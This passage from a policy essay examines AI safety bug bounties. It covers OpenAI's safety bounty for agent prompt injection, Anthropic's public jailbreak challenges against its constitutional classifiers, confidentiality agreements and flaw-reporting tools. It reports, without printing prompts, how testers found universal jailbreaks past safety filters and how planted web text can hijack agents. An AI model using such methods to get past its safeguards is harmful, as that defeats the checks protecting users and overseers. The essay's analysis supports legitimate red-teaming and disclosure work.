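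Participants must also sign a confidentiality agreement. In OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 programmes, it covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Applicants to the July programme must sign one too. Anthropic's agreement lets participants reveal only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. In ordinary software security, CISA and its partners advise against such blanket agreements. Publishing a prompt that unlocks weapons advice is riskier than publishing a flaw that a vendor has already patched, but that would not justify secrecy about how many people tried to find such prompts or how many succeeded.

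### OpenAI's public safety bounty

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but don't meet the usual definition of a security flaw. It mainly covers agents, AI products that can browse websites and take actions for a user. People can claim a reward for showing that text planted on a web page can take over a visitor's agent and make it leak private data or do something harmful. They can also claim one for finding an agent taking other potentially harmful actions, if the harm is plausible and material.

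A prompt injection has to work at least half the time to qualify for a bounty. Models can respond differently to the same input, so a rule like this saves staff from investigating results that nobody can reproduce. But the threshold is high. If an attacker's web page reached 10,000 agents and took over 5% of them, it would harm 500 users, but reporting it would not earn a bounty.

The other two categories protect OpenAI at least as much as the public. One covers leaks of the company's proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning, and the other covers ways to get round account bans and controls on automated use. Bias is not a listed category. Jailbreaks are also out of scope, and OpenAI's example is getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. Researchers with more serious jailbreaks must wait for a private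 programme that covers their subject.

OpenAI may also pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take discrete steps to fix them. The second condition retains much of the company's 2023 objection to safety bounties, since a researcher who documents a serious weakness that nobody knows how to fix would struggle to qualify.

### Rewards for safety and security

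Quinn, a reporter for the technology site Digit, put the top reward in the Safety Bug Bounty at $7,500. OpenAI's security bounty then paid up to $100,000. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported that the company had raised that limit from $20,000 a year earlier.

The gap widened in November 2026, when OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that reports of critical security flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and other core products could now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional ones could still earn $100,000, and bonuses could bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI pays more for well-documented reports, gives larger bonuses to regular contributors and sets aside money for testing newly launched features. It also topped up rewards from the previous 30 days for findings that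 would have earned more under the new rates.

The highest security payment is about 23 times the $7,500 that OpenAI offered when it launched the public safety programme, but only about three and a half times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak. The jailbreak reward also exceeds the $30,000 base reward for an ordinary critical security flaw. OpenAI is evidently willing to pay well for a safety finding when it has chosen the danger, written the test and approved the tester. It pays less through the public programme, which accepts a wider range of problems.

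Some of the difference is reasonable, since one security flaw might expose the data of millions of customers. It also fits Elazari Bar On's point that companies pay according to what a flaw could cost them.

### How common these programmes are

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have some kind of bounty. The Future of Life Institute found no public programme at the other four companies in its AI Safety Index, which are China's DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and France's Mistral. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may give companies a further reason to start one, because it lists bug bounties as an example of how a developer can monitor a model after release.

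Piao and colleagues looked much further, at the public policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, with information up to August 2025. They found that 40% ran a bug bounty of some kind, while 36% had no public way for outsiders to report a flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems at all. The study sorts the companies into three groups:

- 46 companies (17%) were "proactive" and made clear how outsiders could report AI flaws.
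- 115 companies (44%) were "silent", with a reporting channel but no policy of their own on AI flaws.
- 103 companies (39%) were "restrictive".

The labels overstate both how welcoming and how hostile the industry was. Eight of the proactive companies, including OpenAI, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing. Of the restrictive companies, 96 had no reporting channel, and only seven had explicitly refused reports about AI. Silence did not always mean refusal, since Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code despite having no stated policy on AI flaws. The study also could not cover private bounties.

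The policies that did discuss AI accepted familiar security problems much more often than unsafe behaviour. When they described a flaw by the security rule it broke, such as one customer gaining access to another's data, they accepted it in 29 of 32 mentions. They accepted prompt injection in 10 of 14, harmful or insecure output in 10 of 22, jailbreaks in 3 of 11 and hallucinations, where a model makes things up, in 1 of 7. Bias was mostly absent, though the travel company Skyscanner gave researchers a sample query to help them test its AI for it.

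This leaves out much of the harm that reaches the public. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving these companies. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it may overrepresent problems that make good news stories. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least set up dedicated channels for these reports, track the trends and share data with outside researchers, though they don't ask companies to pay for the reports.

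## How far the programmes let outsiders check developers' claims

A bounty is useful to a company whenever someone reports a flaw its own staff missed. Brundage and colleagues also wanted bounties to help outsiders judge whether the company's claims are true. How well a programme does this depends on how hard people searched and how much the company publishes about the search.

### What an unclaimed reward proves

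One valid report can refute a developer's claim, but an unclaimed reward supports it only as far as the search was likely to succeed. An invented example gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a flaw exists, and each hunter independently has a 1% chance of finding it if it does. The chance that *n* hunters all miss an existing flaw is 0.99ⁿ. If there is no flaw, they are certain to find nothing. After *n* hunters have found nothing, Bayes' theorem gives:

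probability that the flaw exists = 0.99ⁿ / (1 + 0.99ⁿ)

This comes to about 47% after 10 hunters and 27% after 100. It takes nearly 300 to bring it down to 5%.

Real programmes rarely meet the assumptions behind these figures. If 100 hunters try the same well-known methods, they tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case they count as one hunter, and the probability stays at almost 50%. Low pay may attract people with less skill or less time. If each hunter's chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, 100 of them provide only about as much evidence as ten did before. Low pay also gives someone who finds the flaw less reason to report it. If the flaw falls outside the programme's scope, the programme gives nobody a financial reason to look for it, so an unclaimed reward provides almost no evidence.

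### The tests of Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a real case in enough detail to apply this reasoning. The company invited outsiders to attack a prototype of the classifiers that guarded its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

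Participants searched seriously, averaging about 16 hours each. Anthropic counted people as active only if they had sent at least 15 queries and the filters had blocked them at least three times. But the figures don't show how likely each person was to succeed. In the invented example, 183 failures would leave a 14% probability of a flaw if each hunter had a 1% chance of finding it, and 45% if each had a 0.1% chance. The clean record was also for a prototype that Anthropic did not think practical to release, because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

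Anthropic then built a cheaper version that refused fewer harmless questions, and opened it to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Entrants now faced eight questions, all about chemical weapons. On the third day Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak, and that another method was borderline. The four received $55,000 in total, including extra prizes for two who had not qualified for the original ones.

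If the test had closed after five days, it too would have recorded no successes. The late successes may be partly due to the prizes, or simply to the extra time, and it's impossible to tell which from the published results.

Estimates of how hard the jailbreak was to find depend on which participants are counted. Anthropic's main figures cover 339 people who each passed at least one question and together spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Anthropic also reported the totals for everyone who tried it, which were 13,960 people and more than 10,000 hours. The smaller group is probably the better measure of skilled effort, but a company that wanted to impress the public could quote only the larger one.

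The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader quickly told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them as attacks appeared. Keeping the filters fixed made the test less realistic but a better check of that version of the system.

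Anthropic had acknowledged that some universal jailbreaks might get through its filters, but said that the filters made them much harder to find. The one successful jailbreak can't refute that claim. To test it, outsiders need to know how much work the attack took and how much it would have taken without the filters. Anthropic's own automated test compared the model with and without filters, but on ordinary jailbreaks. Of 10,000 computer-generated attempts, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. The public test had no unguarded model for comparison.

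Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that a bounty on the first system had turned up one universal jailbreak, and that further testing had found two broad kinds of attack that still worked. Anthropic then built a new system, and in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging because Anthropic designed the new system for everyday use, unlike the prototype. But 1,700 hours is less than half the time that skilled participants spent on the public test of the older filters, including time after someone broke them, so the result shows only that no universal jailbreak has been found yet.

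### What people outside the company can see

These calculations are possible only because Anthropic published the size of the search along with its result. For a private programme, outsiders have to trust the company's figures. Under the confidentiality agreements for Anthropic's current programme and OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty, a participant who thought the company had wrongly rejected a jailbreak could not say so in public. The February 2025 test was easier to check, because anyone could try it and Anthropic named the winners.

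OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 asked the public for examples of harmful or risky output. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credit for its services, but it had not published the entries when Levermore described the contest in a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in the first half of 2023. One researcher thought that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, mainly because of mistakes in how the contest was set up. Without the entries, outsiders could not tell whether the public had found little or the judges had overlooked something.

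The same difficulty affects OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which runs on Bugcrowd's platform. A few days after its launch, Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the platform showed two rewards, averaging $500. By June 2026 the total had reached six, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay. The average for the previous three months was $250, which is the minimum payment, so every reward in those months must have been $250.

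OpenAI announced the public launch of its safety bounty programme on 25 March 2026, which fits Quinn's count of two rewards in the first few days. The essay gives a start date of July 2025, which may refer to a private phase, and treats six rewards as a low total for a programme that began then. If the six rewards came in about three months, the programme was paying for roughly two findings a month. OpenAI's security bounty had paid for 417 by the time of Quinn's article, or about a dozen a month over three years. At that rate, the safety programme was much less productive, though the raw totals exaggerate the difference.

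The essay offers three explanations for the low count. OpenAI's systems may be mostly robust, which the essay presents as the most likely explanation. Too few people may know about the programme and look for flaws. Or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The essay has no direct evidence for any of these, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects, or why.

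Some indirect evidence suggests that too few people know about these programmes. In discussions held in the summer of 2025, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *FLARE-AI*) found that many researchers who look for flaws in AI didn't know how to report them, particularly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Awareness may have improved since then, because the public safety bounty had not yet opened. The programme's terms could also explain part of the low count, since they exclude jailbreaks and any prompt injection that works less than half the time. The systems may also be robust, but six small rewards are weak evidence of that when nobody outside OpenAI and Bugcrowd knows how many people searched for flaws.

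The essay recommends that companies publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Hunters could then avoid spending time on findings that don't qualify. Publication would also help outsiders distinguish a programme that receives few valid reports from one that rejects them.

### The case for secrecy and the case for sharing

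Some secrecy is justified, and the reasons for it become stronger as models improve. Levermore favoured trying safety bounties but was not confident that they would keep doing more good than harm. Bounties encourage people to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and that behaviour can be worse when the model is more capable. Participants might pass on a method for getting weapons instructions. They might also test on the open internet whether a model can copy itself to other computers, while professional testers would use a sealed-off system. Levermore therefore recommended that organisers review the risks every year and end the bounties if the risks became too great.

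Alex Rice, then chief technology officer of HackerOne, told Levermore that well-resourced criminals would probably find such weaknesses anyway, and that a bounty makes it more likely that well-meaning people find them first. HackerOne earns money from bounties, but his argument is reasonable for flaws that a developer can fix quickly. It is weaker for flaws with no known remedy, because finding them first gives the developer little more than a warning.

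Levermore's argument is mainly about who should test dangerous models and under what conditions, and it does not support keeping everything secret afterwards. Levermore worried that people who would have posted a striking failure on social media might instead sell it to the developer under a confidentiality agreement, depriving the public and policymakers of a warning. Brundage and colleagues had counted it as an advantage that users might report a problem to the company before going to the press. Whether that is an advantage depends on what the company does with the report. Levermore wanted organisers to publish submissions by default and to explain publicly whenever they considered one too dangerous to release.

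Longpre and colleagues make a more practical case for sharing flaw reports. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Nine allowed some form of public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but they found little evidence that AI developers published reports or passed them to competitors. Sharing matters because one flaw can affect several companies' models. A researcher who finds such a flaw has to work out whom to tell and fill in a different form for each recipient, and a company that hears of it first has a competitive reason to keep quiet.

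FLARE-AI is the reporting tool they built to deal with this. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise the person fills in a form of up to 30 fields, six of them required, and FLARE-AI turns the answers into a standard report that other computer systems can read. It suggests recipients from among dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the person chooses which ones receive the report. People can also download the report without sending it.

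If a report goes to a public database as well as to the developer, the developer no longer controls the only record of it. Outsiders could eventually count how many flaws were reported and how many the company acknowledged. That would help with the questions about OpenAI's programme. But FLARE-AI pays nothing, and people bound by a bounty's confidentiality agreement could not use it to share their findings. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason the tool does not store reports by default. They consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

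### From too few hunters to too many reports

Brundage and colleagues feared that bounties might attract too few hunters. In 2026 several established security bounties instead received too many reports, because AI had made it easy to write a plausible one. In January the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, left the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme for open-source software. HackerOne stopped taking submissions to the programme at the end of March. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) attributes both decisions to more reports than the recipients could handle. According to heise online's *Due to AI*, Nextcloud, a maker of file-sharing software, similarly suspended payments and now accepts only reports that people have checked themselves and can support with screenshots.

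Google warned in March of a surge in AI-generated reports to its open-source bounty. Some included invented explanations of how an attack would work, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Others identified real coding mistakes in places where they could do little harm. Google demanded stronger proof and stopped paying for some minor flaws. When this was not enough, it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products on 1 October, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Google expects to give an update in early 2027, Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Its separate bounty for AI products stayed open.

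Under rules that the code-hosting company GitHub (2026) introduced on 27 July, newcomers to its bounty can send up to four reports before they have to show a good record, so someone with a single good finding can still take part. A critical flaw earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in a new invitation-only one, which people can enter by finding one critical flaw or several lesser ones. The best pay now goes to people with a continuing relationship with the company. In an AI safety bounty, that could make testers less willing to criticise the developer publicly.

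These are all ordinary security programmes, and a flood of reports may affect a safety bounty differently. A large number of reports would be poor evidence of a thorough search, because a thousand people who ask the same AI model to look for flaws are using much the same method. But AI can search well. Keverenge notes that one of Google's AI agents found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web applications. If outsiders could use tools that good on a developer's models, an unclaimed reward would be stronger evidence for the developer's claims.

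Someone would still have to judge what the tools found. Anthropic could handle more than 300,000 conversations from the main group of participants in its public test because the test had set questions and an automatic grader. The grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic estimated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of the results. Judging submissions to OpenAI's public safety bounty involves deciding whether an agent's action could plausibly cause material harm, which is much harder to do automatically.
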